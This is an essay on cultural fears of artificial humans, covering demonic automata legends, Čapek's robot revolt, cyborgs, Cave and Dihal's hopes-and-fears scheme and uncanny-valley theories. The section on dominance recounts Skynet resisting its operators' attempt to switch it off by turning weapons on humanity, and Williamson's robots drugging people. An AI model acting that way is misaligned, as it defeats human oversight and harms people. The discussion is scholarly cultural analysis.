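# Fear of Artificial Humans: Demonic Automata, Machine Uprisings and Cyborgs in Fiction and Public Opinion

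## Three kinds of artificial human and the fears attached to them

Artificial humans are made beings that look or act like people, whether they are built from clockwork, clay, flesh or software with a body. Storytellers have imagined them for nearly three thousand years. In Homer's *Iliad* (about the eighth century BCE), the disabled smith-god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens who speak, understand and help him at his forge. In the *Argonautica*, a Greek epic of the third century BCE, the bronze giant Talos patrols the shore of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, read such figures as fairly plain hopes for a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Darker stories appeared in Western Europe from about the thirteenth century, and the fears in them have since centred on three rather different kinds of being.

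One kind of artificial human is the statue with a spirit inside it. Medieval rumour credited the scholars Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus with bronze heads that could answer any question. In the stories the head ends up broken, sometimes by people who mistrusted it. Magic brought the artificial men of this period to life. According to Philosophy News' *History of Robots*, that magic might come from God or from a darker force that the magician controlled, so anyone who heard a statue speak had reason to suspect a demon.

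Another kind is the servant that revolts. In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a factory mass-produces artificial workers, who rise up and destroy the people who made them.

Another kind is the person who becomes more machine than human. In C. L. Moore's story "No Woman Born" (1944), a dancer's mind lives on in a robot body, and she soon comes to prefer this to being human.

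### Automata, robots, androids, cyborgs and AI

An automaton is a machine built to move by itself, usually by clockwork, water or air, and often in the shape of a person or animal. The *Automata* entry in the SF Encyclopedia, an online reference work on science fiction, argues that an automaton is never conscious and, because it does not think, cannot be a slave. By the same reasoning, it cannot rebel. A storyteller who wants a clockwork figure to do harm on purpose has to give it a mind, which turns it into a robot, or have another being control it.

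"Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, as the MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* explains. The word now usually means a machine that carries out physical tasks automatically, such as a welding arm in a car factory. Most robots look nothing like people, and those with a roughly human shape are called humanoid robots.

Čapek's robots were made of synthetic organic matter and contained no metal. In *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, a 1935 newspaper column, Čapek (1996) objected to the tin men that had replaced them. He refused any responsibility for the idea that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, which he called either an "unforgivable overvaluation of mechanics" or an insult to life. His own robots could rebel because he had imagined them as an alternative form of living matter on the way to acquiring souls.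 Later uprising stories mostly kept the revolt but dropped the biology that, in his view, made it possible.

"Android" means "manlike". The SF Encyclopedia's *Androids* entry traces the word's first appearance in English to 1727, when it referred to the artificial man that Albertus Magnus had supposedly tried to make. Early users applied it to automata. In the 1940s, science fiction writers began to use "robot" for metal machines and "android" for artificial humans made of flesh, and by their convention Čapek's robots are androids. Engineers and most newspapers use "android" for a humanoid robot made to pass for human. The novelist Philip K. Dick, whose androids are among the best known, hardly distinguished the two terms.

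A cyborg, by contrast, starts as a living body. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline (1960) coined the word from "cybernetic organism" in *Cyborgs and Space*. They meant a body extended by outside components that work with it as one self-regulating system, in the way that the body already regulates its own heartbeat or temperature. The system had to run without conscious attention so that astronauts could adapt to space without tending equipment all day. The SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* entry counts people with prosthetic limbs as elementary cases. Nothing in the original proposal is sinister, and Clynes and Kline presented the cyborg as a way to free people to explore.

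The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 research proposal and refers to an ability, with no particular body implied. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which reports on four expert workshops held in 2017 and 2018, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of intelligence as "the sorts of things that minds can do". Robots and AI are therefore distinct, though they sometimes overlap. Many robots are not especially intelligent, as Cave, Coughlan and Dihal point out in *Scary Robots*, and an AI system need not act physically on anything.

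A single character can fall under several of these words. The killer in *The Terminator* (1984) is a robot that passes for a man, which makes it an android. It runs on AI, and it is called a cyborg in the film because living tissue covers its metal frame. Skynet, the computer network that sends it, has no body of its own.

The Royal Society gives three reasons why thinking machines are so often imagined with human bodies. First, people in the West take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, much as they picture gods and angels in human form. Second, they imagine machines doing human jobs, so they picture metal versions of the people who do them. Third, film and television need machines that actors can play. Cave and colleagues think people who picture AI with a body may worry about armed robots and overlook biased algorithms because algorithms have no body.

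### Four hopes and four fears

The fullest attempt to sort these stories is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) by Cave, a philosopher who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and Dihal, who worked there with him. It surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear.

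| Hope | What people want | Paired fear | What they dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer, healthier lives | Inhumanity | Losing their identity and becoming more machine than human |
| Ease | A life free of work | Obsolescence | Losing their jobs and their usefulness |
| Gratification | Pleasure and company on demand | Alienation | Preferring machines, until people no longer need one another |
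| Dominance | Power over others, for instance through better weapons | Uprising | Their own machines turning on them |

In their report on a British survey that tested the scheme, Cave and colleagues explain that each hope leads to the next. People first want to stay alive and well, then to be free of drudgery, then to fill the time they have gained with whatever pleases them, and finally to have the strength to protect this pleasant life from others.

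Whether a hope or its matching fear comes true depends on control. A machine doing a person's job, for example, can realise the hope for ease or the fear of obsolescence. A worker who chooses to hand over a dull task and keeps an income gains leisure, while one whose employer makes the choice loses a livelihood. Cave and Dihal go further, arguing that the hopes are inherently unstable because the conditions that would fulfil each one also make the bad outcome possible.

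Dominance shows how the instability works. Suppose a government wants a defence system that will beat its enemies'. Soldiers get tired and commanders take time to decide, so it gives the work to a machine. The machine is more useful the better it can judge a situation for itself and the less it has to wait for permission, but each such improvement removes a chance for a person to step in. In the *Terminator* films, the American military puts Skynet in charge of its strategic weapons. The network becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to switch it off, it uses the weapons against humanity. The arsenal that made the country strong destroys the country because people no longer control the weapons.

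Cave and Dihal describe an underlying, conflicted desire for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". In the summary of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal writes that the qualities machines would need to fulfil our hopes are the ones that would let them choose not to fulfil them.

This argument assumes that great ability brings a will of its own, which a sceptic could deny. Čapek denied it for anything made of cogwheels. A network that could win a war without wanting anything would have superhuman capacity and no objection to its subhuman status. Yet people can lose control of a machine that never disobeys. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm follow their orders so literally that they are ready to drug or lobotomise anyone who is unhappy. Hope and fear therefore remain linked even without the assumption, but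 the result is not a revolt.

Some independent evidence supports putting control at the centre. The Royal Society's write-up reports an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. The same theme came up when members of the British public discussed machine learning with scientists. This evidence is only suggestive, because the write-up condenses workshop discussions and is not presented as a systematic review.

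The choice of works is a more serious limit. Cave and colleagues present the four pairs as a map of "Anglophone Western" narratives, and other countries tell different stories. Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but the Royal Society notes that this embodied AI is more often a friend or a tool than a slave. The usual picture of an intelligent machine is the Terminator in Britain and Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, in Japan. In a University of Edinburgh talk announced as *Imagining AI*, Dihal goes further and describes AI in the West as a product of the white male imagination. She and Cave later ran a project on other traditions from 2018 to 2022, which led to an edited book, also called *Imagining AI*, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

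Commercial and storytelling pressures also skew the sample, even within English. Producers finance films that resemble earlier successes, and a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. A count of stories therefore overstates how afraid people are, and a catalogue like Cave and Dihal's is better evidence of which fears audiences encounter than of how many people hold them.

### Where the three kinds belong

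The rebellious robot clearly belongs under uprising, but uprising is less closely tied to dominance than the table suggests. Čapek's robots are factory workers whose owners hoped for cheap labour and a life of ease, but the hope ended in a massacre. The television series *Westworld* and *Humans* begin with the hope of gratification. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* describes their artificial people as on hand to satisfy every need and desire until they reject their servitude. It seems that any hope that requires a servant with a mind could end in uprising. The pairing holds better if dominance includes power over the machines as well as over a foreign enemy, because every owner of a thinking servant is then a kind of ruler, whatever the servant is for.

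The cyborg belongs under inhumanity, the fear that Cave and Dihal pair with the wish for a longer life. Moore's dancer fits closely, since her robot body keeps her alive. The astronaut of Clynes and Kline fits less closely, because the machinery lets a person live somewhere new rather than postponing death. In both cases the danger is that the person changes, not that a servant turns on its master, and the person may welcome the change. The dancer is content, and only those who knew her before are alarmed, perhaps wrongly. This makes inhumanity an odder fear than uprising, whose victims would object to what was done to them.

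The demonic automaton is the hardest to fit into the scheme. Cave and Dihal tell the legend that the philosopher René Descartes, grieving for his daughter Francine, had a clockwork copy of her made and took it on a voyage to Sweden in 1649. Sailors forced open its casket, the mechanical child sat up to greet them, and the horrified crew threw it overboard. The story is probably apocryphal. Descartes's motive fits the scheme well enough, as an attempt to overcome death, but the sailors' fear does not. They had hoped for nothing from the figure, and it had not disobeyed or harmed anyone. Its movement alone frightened them.

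The tales of the Prussian writer E. T. A. Hoffmann come nearer to the four pairs. In "The Sandman" (1816), a young man falls in love with a woman named Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton and goes mad. The plot could be read as gratification turning into alienation, but the SF Encyclopedia's entry on automata describes the artifice in Hoffmann as so wondrous that it looks like the work of the Devil, who uses it to imitate human beings and draw them into madness. In such a story, the will comes from outside the machine and is disguised by it, whereas Skynet's will arises in the machine itself.

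One could still call this a loss of control, since a possessed figure answers to someone other than its owner, but the remedy would be different. A frightened owner of robots wants a reliable way to stop them, while a frightened spectator of an automaton wants to know what is inside it. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* entry, the fictional counterparts of the first real automata seem to have been either hoaxes or "manifestations of diabolism", so in both cases someone, human or demon, was inside. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a man was hidden in a famous chess-playing automaton.

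## Automata taken for the work of demons

The suspicion that someone must be inside a moving figure comes from an old idea about motion. Aristotle held that living things move themselves at will, while lifeless things move according to their material, so earth and water sink and air and fire rise. "Automaton" comes from Greek roots meaning "self-moving", and the historian Jessica Riskin (2016), in *Frolicsome Engines*, describes such machines as lifeless objects that seemed to have the defining feature of life. Ancient engineers often drove them with siphons. Siphons carry water upwards, against its supposed nature, and tend to work in fits and starts, so a mechanical bird that drinks from one seems to choose when to drink.

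Someone who accepts Aristotle's rule and sees a bronze arm rise can attribute the movement either to a hidden part of the figure or to a living thing. Christian theologians worked out the second explanation in some detail.

### Why a statue could not move itself

In *City of God*, written early in the fifth century, Augustine quoted a text attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage. Hermes praises temple statues as "animated and full of sensation and spirit", able to foretell the future and to cause or cure disease. He explains that his ancestors could not make souls, so they called up the souls of demons or angels and joined them to the images. Augustine accepted most of this explanation but rejected the praise. He wrote that the idols have no life or sensation of their own, but that a wicked art ties unclean spirits to them, and these spirits take the worshippers captive.

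Some eight centuries later, in *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Thomas Aquinas argued against people who accepted that magic could make a statue move or even speak but credited the stars rather than spirits. He replied that only things with souls can move themselves, so the stars could not give a statue self-movement without also giving it a soul. A soul, however, would turn the statue into a new kind of thing, and matter takes on a new nature only by losing its old one. A sculptor changes only the shape of the copper, so the statue is still copper and cannot have gained a soul.

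Aquinas also argued that anything that moves itself by a principle of life must be able to sense. Sensing requires touch, and touch requires an organ with a balanced mixture of qualities, which stone, wax and metal lack. Even a living statue would not explain the reports, he thought, because the stars unaided could generate only the lowest animals, the sort he believed came from rotting matter, and no such animal could answer questions about hidden things.

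The understanding behind a speaking statue therefore had to come from somewhere else, and Aquinas found a clue to its source in the magicians' use of words and written characters. He argued that a word or sign has no effect except through a mind that understands it, so the magician must be addressing someone. He concluded that this being could not be good, because the same arts served theft, adultery and murder, and because a good intelligence would not let magicians entice it with lies. In Jewish legend, written characters also bring the clay golem to life, but without any demon.

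In *De operationibus occultis naturae*, a letter to a knight about the hidden workings of nature, Aquinas compared magical images to a carpenter's saw, which cuts only while the carpenter moves it. He argued that the image likewise has no power of its own and that a demon works through it.

Aquinas's argument applies only to statues that speak, reason and know secrets, and it depends on ruling out every natural cause. A figure driven by a falling weight inside it does not move itself, so nothing in his reasoning makes it demonic. He even remarked that the works of clever artisans look wondrous to people who cannot see how the artisans produce them. But spectators could not tell from the outside whether a weight or a demon moved a figure. Those who had never heard of such weights could explain the movement only by a demon, unless the place where the figure stood suggested a better explanation.

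### Courts, churches and clocks

At the château of Hesdin in northern France, the setting suggested that the automata were a joke, since guests knew that the count had paid for them and that his household enjoyed the results. The château's account books mention mechanical monkeys, an elephant and a goat in the late thirteenth century, and Riskin describes how the collection grew over the next two hundred years. Figures sprayed visitors with water, and a device struck them in the face and covered them with flour or coal dust. Anyone who tried to read a book of ballads on a lectern got soaked. By 1580 such waterworks had become so common that they bored the essayist Michel de Montaigne on his travels through Europe.

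Churches had even more automata than palaces did. In the fifteenth century pilgrims came to Boxley Abbey in Kent to see the Rood of Grace, a crucified Christ that could frown, smile or bite its lip. Strings of hair moved its eyes and lips, but some pilgrims may well have believed that a spirit did. Aquinas had attributed magicians' statues to demons, but in his letter he allowed that God and the good angels could also act through lifeless things, as when a saint's relics cured the sick. His theory could therefore also treat a church's statue as holy. Mechanical devils that rolled their eyes and stuck out their tongues stood in sacristies too. They were presumably meant to frighten people, but the clergy who displayed them knew that a craftsman had made them.

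The historian E. R. Truitt, in *Medieval Robots* (2015), reports that medieval people credited automata to skilled artisans, mysterious cosmic forces or demons. The explanation they chose depended partly on where they lived. Cave and Dihal, drawing on Truitt, note that the Byzantine Empire and the Arab world kept up the mechanical arts while the Latin West lost them. Around 850, for example, the Banu Musa brothers in what is now Iraq published a book of devices that included a water-powered organ. Westerners therefore heard of automata mainly as the possessions of foreign courts. According to *Paleotechnic Machines in the Middle Ages*, a review of Truitt's book in Origins, Latin Christians had made automata part of their own societies by the middle of the fifteenth century, but first had to overcome a religious fear of demonic magic and a worldly suspicion of those courts.

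Hesdin's machines were running long before that date, so acceptance was probably gradual and began with people rich enough to own a machine. According to an interview with the New Books Network, Truitt also credits clocks and clockwork with helping to change how people talked about automata. Everyone can see a clock's hands move, and nobody needs a spirit to explain the hidden cause.

### Talos, Gerbert and Albertus

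The myth of Talos, the oldest automaton in the usual list, involves no demon. *Ancient myths reveal early fantasies* (2019) describes the work of the classicist Adrienne Mayor, who traces the myth to Hesiod and calls it one of the earliest conceptions of a robot. In her account, Zeus commissions Hephaestus to make the giant to protect Crete. A single tube carries ichor, the life-fluid of the gods, from his head to his foot. Talos marches around the island three times a day until the sorceress Medea removes a bolt at his ankle and the ichor drains out.

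The best-known version, the *Argonautica* of Apollonius Rhodius, differs on several of these points. Scholars put the poet's birth between 296 and 260 BCE, and he set the poem in a heroic age that was already remote legend. His Talos is the last survivor of a race of bronze men, which makes him less obviously a machine. The bolt comes from another ancient version. In this one, Medea calls on the spirits of death and fixes the giant with a hostile stare, and he grazes his ankle on a rock and bleeds to death. Dickinson College Commentaries, in notes on the episode, calls the fight an unusual kind of single combat and suggests that Medea may be the true Homeric hero of the poem. Apollonius seems to have wanted a formidable opponent for her. The Argonauts fear Talos because he throws boulders at them, and the only spirits in the scene are the ones Medea calls on.

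The first of these stories to include a devil appears in the English monk William of Malmesbury's history of the English kings, written about 1125. It concerns Gerbert of Aurillac, the scholar who became Pope Sylvester II and died in 1003. In William's account, Gerbert studies with a Saracen (a Muslim) and steals the man's most precious book. With the owner in pursuit, he calls up the devil and agrees to serve him for ever in return for his escape. Later Gerbert casts the head of a statue when all the planets are about to begin their courses. The head speaks only to answer yes or no to questions. Gerbert asks whether he will die before he sings mass in Jerusalem, and it answers no. He takes this as a promise of long life and puts off repenting. He then falls ill while preparing to sing mass in a church in Rome called Jerusalem, and dies raving.

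William had doubts, pointing out that ordinary people like to damage scholars' reputations by saying that anyone who excels in an admirable science must be dealing with the devil. He cited the philosopher Boethius, who had made the same complaint. But the manner of Gerbert's death persuaded him. Then he wavered again, observing that God had given Solomon power over demons and could have given Gerbert the same knowledge, though William would not say that God had.

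In the same account, William says that the church at Rheims still had a clock "constructed on mechanical principles" and an organ sounded by the force of heated water, and he offers both as proofs of Gerbert's science. The organ must have been as surprising to hear as a head that said yes and no. But people could go and look at the clock and the organ, whereas the head existed only as a report. It was also tied to a Muslim teacher, and Mental Floss' *Brazen Heads* connects the demonic reading with William's view of Islam as unholy. William's purpose was partly moral, since the trick answer punishes a man whose ambition had made him careless of his soul.

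Albertus Magnus, a Dominican friar who died in 1280, was one of the most learned men of the thirteenth century. *The Mechanical Daughter of Rene Descartes* (Kang, 2017) quotes a version of a legend about him from the *Rosario della vita*, an Italian moral treatise of 1373. Albertus has made a whole metal statue, modelled on the course of the planets, that can reason and speak, and the narrator insists that no diabolical art was involved. While Albertus is out, a monk comes to his cell, hears the statue answer, takes it for an evil idol and breaks it. Albertus returns, furious, and says that the work took him thirty years. When the monk asks whether he could make another, he replies that the planet he needed will not be in the same place for thirty thousand years.

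The monk has no name in this version. The Spanish scholar Alfonso Tostado (1400–1455) identified him as Albertus's pupil Thomas Aquinas, and later tellers kept the name. The famous detail that Aquinas smashed his own teacher's creation therefore entered the story more than a century after both men had died. The role does suit Aquinas. The narrator defends the statue by saying that it ran on the power of the planets, but Aquinas had argued that no such power could make metal speak, so on his own principles he would have had to suspect a demon. It is unclear whether Tostado chose him for that reason.

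Modern retellings sometimes adopt the monk's view. *The Impossible Bleeding Man*, a popular essay on artificial life in Electric Literature, describes the figure's speech as "demoniac", though the treatise of 1373 had denied this.

### Descartes's mechanical daughter

The story of Descartes's automaton has changed over time, and the familiar version, with its grieving father and voyage to Sweden, reverses the point of the original. Kang traced the story to 1699, 49 years after Descartes's death, when a Carthusian monk named Bonaventure d'Argonne included it in a book of anecdotes that he published as "Vigneul-Marville". Adrien Baillet's 1691 biography had already described Descartes's illegitimate daughter, Francine, whose mother was a maid in Amsterdam. Other documents, including one of Descartes's letters, support Baillet's account. Francine was born in 1635 and died of scarlet fever in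 1640.

D'Argonne attributes his two-sentence anecdote to a very zealous Cartesian who maintains that Descartes had no daughter. Descartes, he says, had built an automaton to prove that animals have no souls and are only complicated machines, and his enemies claimed it was his child. When Descartes put it on a ship, the captain opened the case out of curiosity, saw the thing move as if it were alive, thought it was a devil and threw it into the sea. Kang cannot say whether the zealous Cartesian existed or how seriously d'Argonne meant the tale, but its purpose is clearly to explain away an embarrassing child as a respectable experiment.

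The claim that Descartes built automata goes back to Nicolas-Joseph Poisson, an early editor of his works, who in 1670 credited him with a magnetic tightrope walker and a flying pigeon but admitted that he had seen neither. There is no evidence that Descartes built any automaton.

Later writers added most of what now makes the story moving or frightening. Isaac D'Israeli, who brought it into English in 1791, made the figure wooden and the captain Dutch. Anatole France, in a novel of 1892, turned Descartes's companion into a salamander, a spirit of fire, and hinted at a love affair. In a 1923 novel by Gaston Leroux, Descartes himself calls the machine his daughter Francine. Daniel Crevier supplied the date of 1649 in a 1993 history of AI, and Gaby Wood, in her popular *Living Dolls* (2002), added the trip to Sweden and a storm that the captain blames on the doll. By 2011 one reteller had the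 doll howling and grappling with the captain. Kang found the story in at least 39 English and French works since the 1990s, and almost none of their authors knew that the original teller had wanted Francine not to exist. Cave and Dihal's version is one of these later ones, and the wish to overcome death that they find in it is a twentieth-century addition.

The devil was in the story from the start, and so was some condescension towards the man who saw him, whom D'Israeli calls "little versed in science, but greatly addicted to superstition". Kang points out that the Albertus and Descartes legends share a plot, in which a great scholar makes a marvel and a lesser man destroys it because he thinks it diabolical. Because both are fables of intellect defeated by ignorance, they are limited evidence of fear. Their tellers must have expected readers to recognise the frightened monk or captain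 as a type, so the reaction was presumably familiar, but they presented it as something to laugh at or regret.

### The false Maria

Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), written by Thea von Harbou, is set in a future city. The inventor Rotwang has built a metal woman, and a large pentagram hangs on the wall behind her chair. Fredersen, the ruler of the city, has him give her the face of Maria, a preacher whom the workers trust, to destroy that trust. The false Maria goads the workers into wrecking the machines that keep their homes from flooding. Believing that their children have drowned, they call her a witch and burn her at the stake. The flames destroy her human appearance and reveal the metal body.

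The National Academies' *Digital People* (2004) groups this "manipulative female robot" with the murderous androids of the *Terminator* films as imaginary creatures that act evilly. She resembles them only partly, because she never turns on a master for reasons of her own. She does what an industrialist and an inventor built her to do, much as Aquinas's saw cuts where the carpenter pushes it. The two men take the place of the demon.

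The crowd in Lang's *Metropolis*, like the captain in the Descartes story, mistakes a mechanism for magic. But the captain destroyed a harmless machine, whereas the workers burn one that has ruined them, and they are right that it was used against them. D'Argonne's audience could smile at the frightened captain. Lang's could hardly smile at the workers, because by 1927 people could see why someone might want to burn a machine without believing in witches.

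### Was the fear ancient and unbroken?

Cave and Dihal write that the Descartes story sums up nearly three thousand years of hopes and fears about humanlike machines. The demonic stories give little evidence that the fears are that old. Talos is frightening only as any armed guard is to an invader. Cave and Dihal find darker themes only from the thirteenth century, though William's talking head is about a century older. Real Greek machines seem to have been showpieces. Mayor describes a bronze dolphin that leapt and a bronze eagle that appeared to fly at the Olympic Games, two centuries before the *Argonautica*.

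The evidence for amusement and admiration comes from account books, travel diaries and descriptions of machines that people actually saw. The evidence for fear of demons comes mostly from theology about magical statues and from legends written down between 49 and about 120 years after the supposed events. On this evidence, wonder looks at least as common as dread, and it is much better attested.

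The comparison should be discounted somewhat. The people who commissioned the machines also kept the accounts, which would not have recorded a servant who crossed himself at the sight of a mechanical monkey. Truitt's finding that Latin Christians had fears to overcome must also be weighed against the cheerful records from Hesdin. Nobody has counted reactions, and the surviving material probably could not support a count. Still, the record undermines the idea of one continuous fear, since a talking head might be a pope's secret oracle or a friar's masterpiece, depending on who was telling the story.

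The kind of talking head that had damned Gerbert in William's chronicle could also, by the eighteenth century, compete for a scientific prize. The St Petersburg Academy of Sciences offered one for a machine that could produce vowel sounds, and inventors responded with whole talking heads. In 1778 a Frenchman named Mical built a pair that conversed in praise of Louis XVI, though Riskin finds their dialogue dull.

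The most celebrated machines of the period were those of Jacques de Vaucanson, which became famous across Europe in the 1730s. His flute player had jointed fingers, lips that flexed in four directions, and bellows for lungs that blew at three pressures. It really played, and visitors could bring their own flutes to check. His mechanical duck ate grain and appeared to excrete it, but the droppings were loaded in advance. According to Electric Literature, King Louis took Vaucanson aside to ask whether he could build an entire artificial man, which sounds more like ambition than alarm.

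Kang (2011), in *Sublime Dreams of Living Machines*, attributes the craze for automata to what the machines stood for. Rationalist thinkers since the Scientific Revolution had described the universe, the state and the human being as mechanical orders, and Vaucanson's figures let people see such an order at work. If living bodies are machines, a lifelike machine no longer offends against nature or needs a demon to move it. Descartes had made this case in the 1640s, using the water-driven figures in the royal gardens as his example.

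Kang's theory explains the enthusiasm of educated people better than that of the paying crowd, some of whom may have come only to see a mechanical duck defecate. It also predicts that the mood would turn once people stopped liking the idea of a mechanical universe, which it did. According to a summary of Kang's book, there was already a backlash during the Enlightenment, before the automaton reached Romantic literature. The sinister automaton in Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816) therefore followed a period of celebration and some decades of second thoughts, and was not a remnant of medieval fear.

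A worry about being fooled may connect the periods. Introducing a group of essays on the long history of artificial intelligence, Truitt lists its old links with deception among the continuities with present debates. The chess-playing Turk, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, kept this worry alive until a fire destroyed it in 1854. Riskin thinks that people no doubt knew it was a hoax but were fascinated anyway, because it dramatised the question of whether a machine could reason. They asked where the player was hiding and did not suppose he was a demon.

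Exposing a trick does not always remove the unease, however. In the 1770s, the Jaquet-Droz family of Swiss clockmakers built an automaton of a lady musician that still plays the harpsichord in Neuchâtel. Visitors know that nobody is inside it. The automaton simulates breathing from an hour before each performance until an hour afterwards, and Riskin writes that people arriving and leaving feel "a certain frisson".

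## Why humanlike figures unsettle people

Some visitors shiver at the breathing mechanical harpsichordist in Neuchâtel even though they know that no demon or hidden player is inside her. In *On the Psychology of the Uncanny*, the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch (1906) proposed an explanation for this kind of unease. He started from the German word *unheimlich*, "uncanny", which suggests that a person is not quite at home in a situation. He argued that people try to fit whatever they meet into what they already know, and feel uneasy when they cannot.

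### Jentsch on doubt about what is alive

Jentsch thought the most dependable cause of this unease was doubt about whether an apparently living thing is alive, or whether a lifeless one might be. He recalled old travellers' tales in which someone sits on what looks like a tree trunk in a forest, and it begins to move because it is a giant snake. The traveller's terror lasts until he knows what is moving. Once he recognises the snake, he fears for his safety instead, which Jentsch counted as a different feeling because the traveller now understands his situation.

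Wax figures produce the same doubt in dim light, when a life-size model is hard to tell from a person. Jentsch thought that small dolls that open and shut their eyes bother hardly anyone, but that life-size machines that dance or blow trumpets unsettle people, especially as the mechanism gets finer and the likeness closer. He extended the idea to epileptic fits, which make the body look like a complicated mechanism, and to corpses, which make people wonder whether some life remains in them.

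If doubt causes the unease, the unease should end when the doubt does. Jentsch noticed that many sensitive people still find a wax figure unpleasant after they have decided that it is wax. He suggested that half-conscious doubts return whenever they notice a new detail, or that the first bad impression lingers. The first suggestion protects his theory but makes it harder to test, because any unease that outlasts the doubt can then count as evidence of a doubt that the person has not noticed.

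### Freud on "The Sandman"

Jentsch admired E. T. A. Hoffmann for leaving readers unsure whether a character is a person or an automaton, while drawing their attention away from the question so that they don't try to settle it. Sigmund Freud took this as a remark about "The Sandman" and disagreed about what makes the story frightening.

In the story, a nurse tells the young Nathanael that the Sandman throws sand into the eyes of children who will not go to bed, then takes the eyes to feed his children on the moon. Nathanael hides in his father's study to see the Sandman and finds that the visitor is the lawyer Coppelius, who threatens to drop burning coals into his eyes. A year later, an explosion kills his father during another of Coppelius's visits. As a student, Nathanael buys a spyglass from an optician named Coppola, uses it to watch a professor's beautiful and strangely still daughter,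 Olimpia, and forgets his fiancée. Then he finds the professor and Coppola fighting over Olimpia, who turns out to be a wooden doll. Coppola carries her off without her eyes, which the professor throws at Nathanael's chest. Nathanael goes mad and recovers, but on a high tower he looks through the spyglass again, tries to throw his fiancée over the edge and jumps to his death.

Freud (1919), in *The Uncanny*, traced the horror of Hoffmann's "The Sandman" to the loss of eyes, which he read as a substitute for castration. He thought that the automaton Olimpia had little to do with it, since Hoffmann treats her with a touch of satire and uses her to mock the young man's idealised love. By the end the reader also knows that Coppola is Coppelius and therefore the Sandman, yet the story is no less uncanny. Freud added that children do not fear their dolls coming to life and may even want it. One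 of his patients had still believed at the age of eight that her dolls would come to life if she stared at them hard enough.

Freud's argument from certainty is good, and it matches what Jentsch saw with wax figures. But it does not fully answer Jentsch's claim, because knowing who the optician is differs from knowing whether the girl is alive. The castration theory rests on Freud's interpretation of dreams and of neurotic patients, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could count against it.

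Freud's more general idea has lasted better. He argued that adults feel the uncanny when something seems to confirm a childhood belief they have given up, such as the belief that objects can be alive or that wishes have power. A talking object in a fairy tale is not uncanny, because the reader accepts from the start that objects talk there. By this reasoning, people who firmly believed that demons lived in statues could be terrified of a statue without finding it uncanny. Only people who had stopped believing would feel it, which fits the fact that Hoffmann's sinister automaton appeared after a century of clockwork marvels.

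### Mori's curve

The idea that now dominates the subject, the uncanny valley, came from the roboticist Masahiro Mori. In 1970, while a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, he published it in a short essay in an obscure Japanese journal, where it attracted almost no attention. *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012) traces the English phrase to a 1978 book on robots by Jasia Reichardt. An authorised translation of Mori's essay, *The Uncanny Valley*, followed in 2012.

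Mori drew a graph of how much affinity people feel for a thing against how closely it resembles a human being. Affinity can fall below zero. An industrial robot is near the origin, because it is only an arm and nobody feels much for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first peak. The curve then drops into a valley, and near the bottom Mori placed a realistic prosthetic hand. It has veins and fingernails and at first passes for real, but someone who shakes it feels a cold, limp grip and recoils. The curve rises again through the puppets of Japanese *bunraku* theatre, which seem nearly human to an absorbed audience at some distance, and reaches a second peak at healthy people.

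Movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. A factory robot becomes more appealing when it moves its gripper like a human hand, whereas a prosthetic hand becomes more eerie when it starts to move. Mori described a robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its smile looked happy at the intended speed and creepy at half speed. He also asked readers to imagine a craftsman who goes down to his workshop at night and sees the mannequins begin to move.

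On Mori's graph, death is a sudden fall from the second peak to the bottom of the valley. This led him to guess that the eerie feeling is part of the instinct for self-preservation. In a footnote, he limited the feeling to dangers that people can come close to, such as corpses and other species, and excluded distant ones such as storms and floods.

Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak of affinity rather than the second. MacDorman (2025) writes in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* that Mori thought androids could never become indistinguishable from people, and that only humanoid robots evoke affinity without the risk of eeriness.

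Mori offered examples but no measurements. Some of the examples mix different kinds of likeness. The prosthetic hand looks very human but does not feel human to the touch, so its place on a single axis of likeness is unclear. In *No Place for Robots*, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson questions the translation of Mori's word *bukimi* as "uncanny" and objects that people now treat the hypothesis almost as a law of nature.

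### What the rival explanations predict

Psychologists have since proposed many causes for the valley. Five make predictions different enough that experiments could, in principle, tell them apart.

| Explanation | What unsettles people | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between categories | A figure that they cannot sort as human or nonhuman | Dislike peaks where they hesitate most |
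| Mismatched features | Parts that differ in realism, such as mechanical eyes in lifelike skin | Of two faces that look equally human overall, they dislike the less consistent one |
| Disease or death | A resemblance to a sick or dead body | Only things that look or feel like bodies cause the reaction |
| Feelings in a machine | The impression that a machine can feel | A machine without a face is unsettling once people believe that it feels |
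| Threat to human distinctiveness | Machines that blur the line between people and everything else | The closer the copy, the greater the threat, with no second peak |

The first explanation derives from Jentsch and the third from Mori. They are compatible, and according to *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether the effect arises from conflicting sensory information or from later thought.

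### Real robot faces

A 2016 study by Maya Mathur and David Reichling led to the most careful test of category conflict. They used photographs of 80 real robot faces and found both an uncanny valley and some preliminary support for the idea that people's dislike is greatest where they are most confused. But the time people took to judge a face did not explain their dislike, and few of the faces were close to the human end of the scale.

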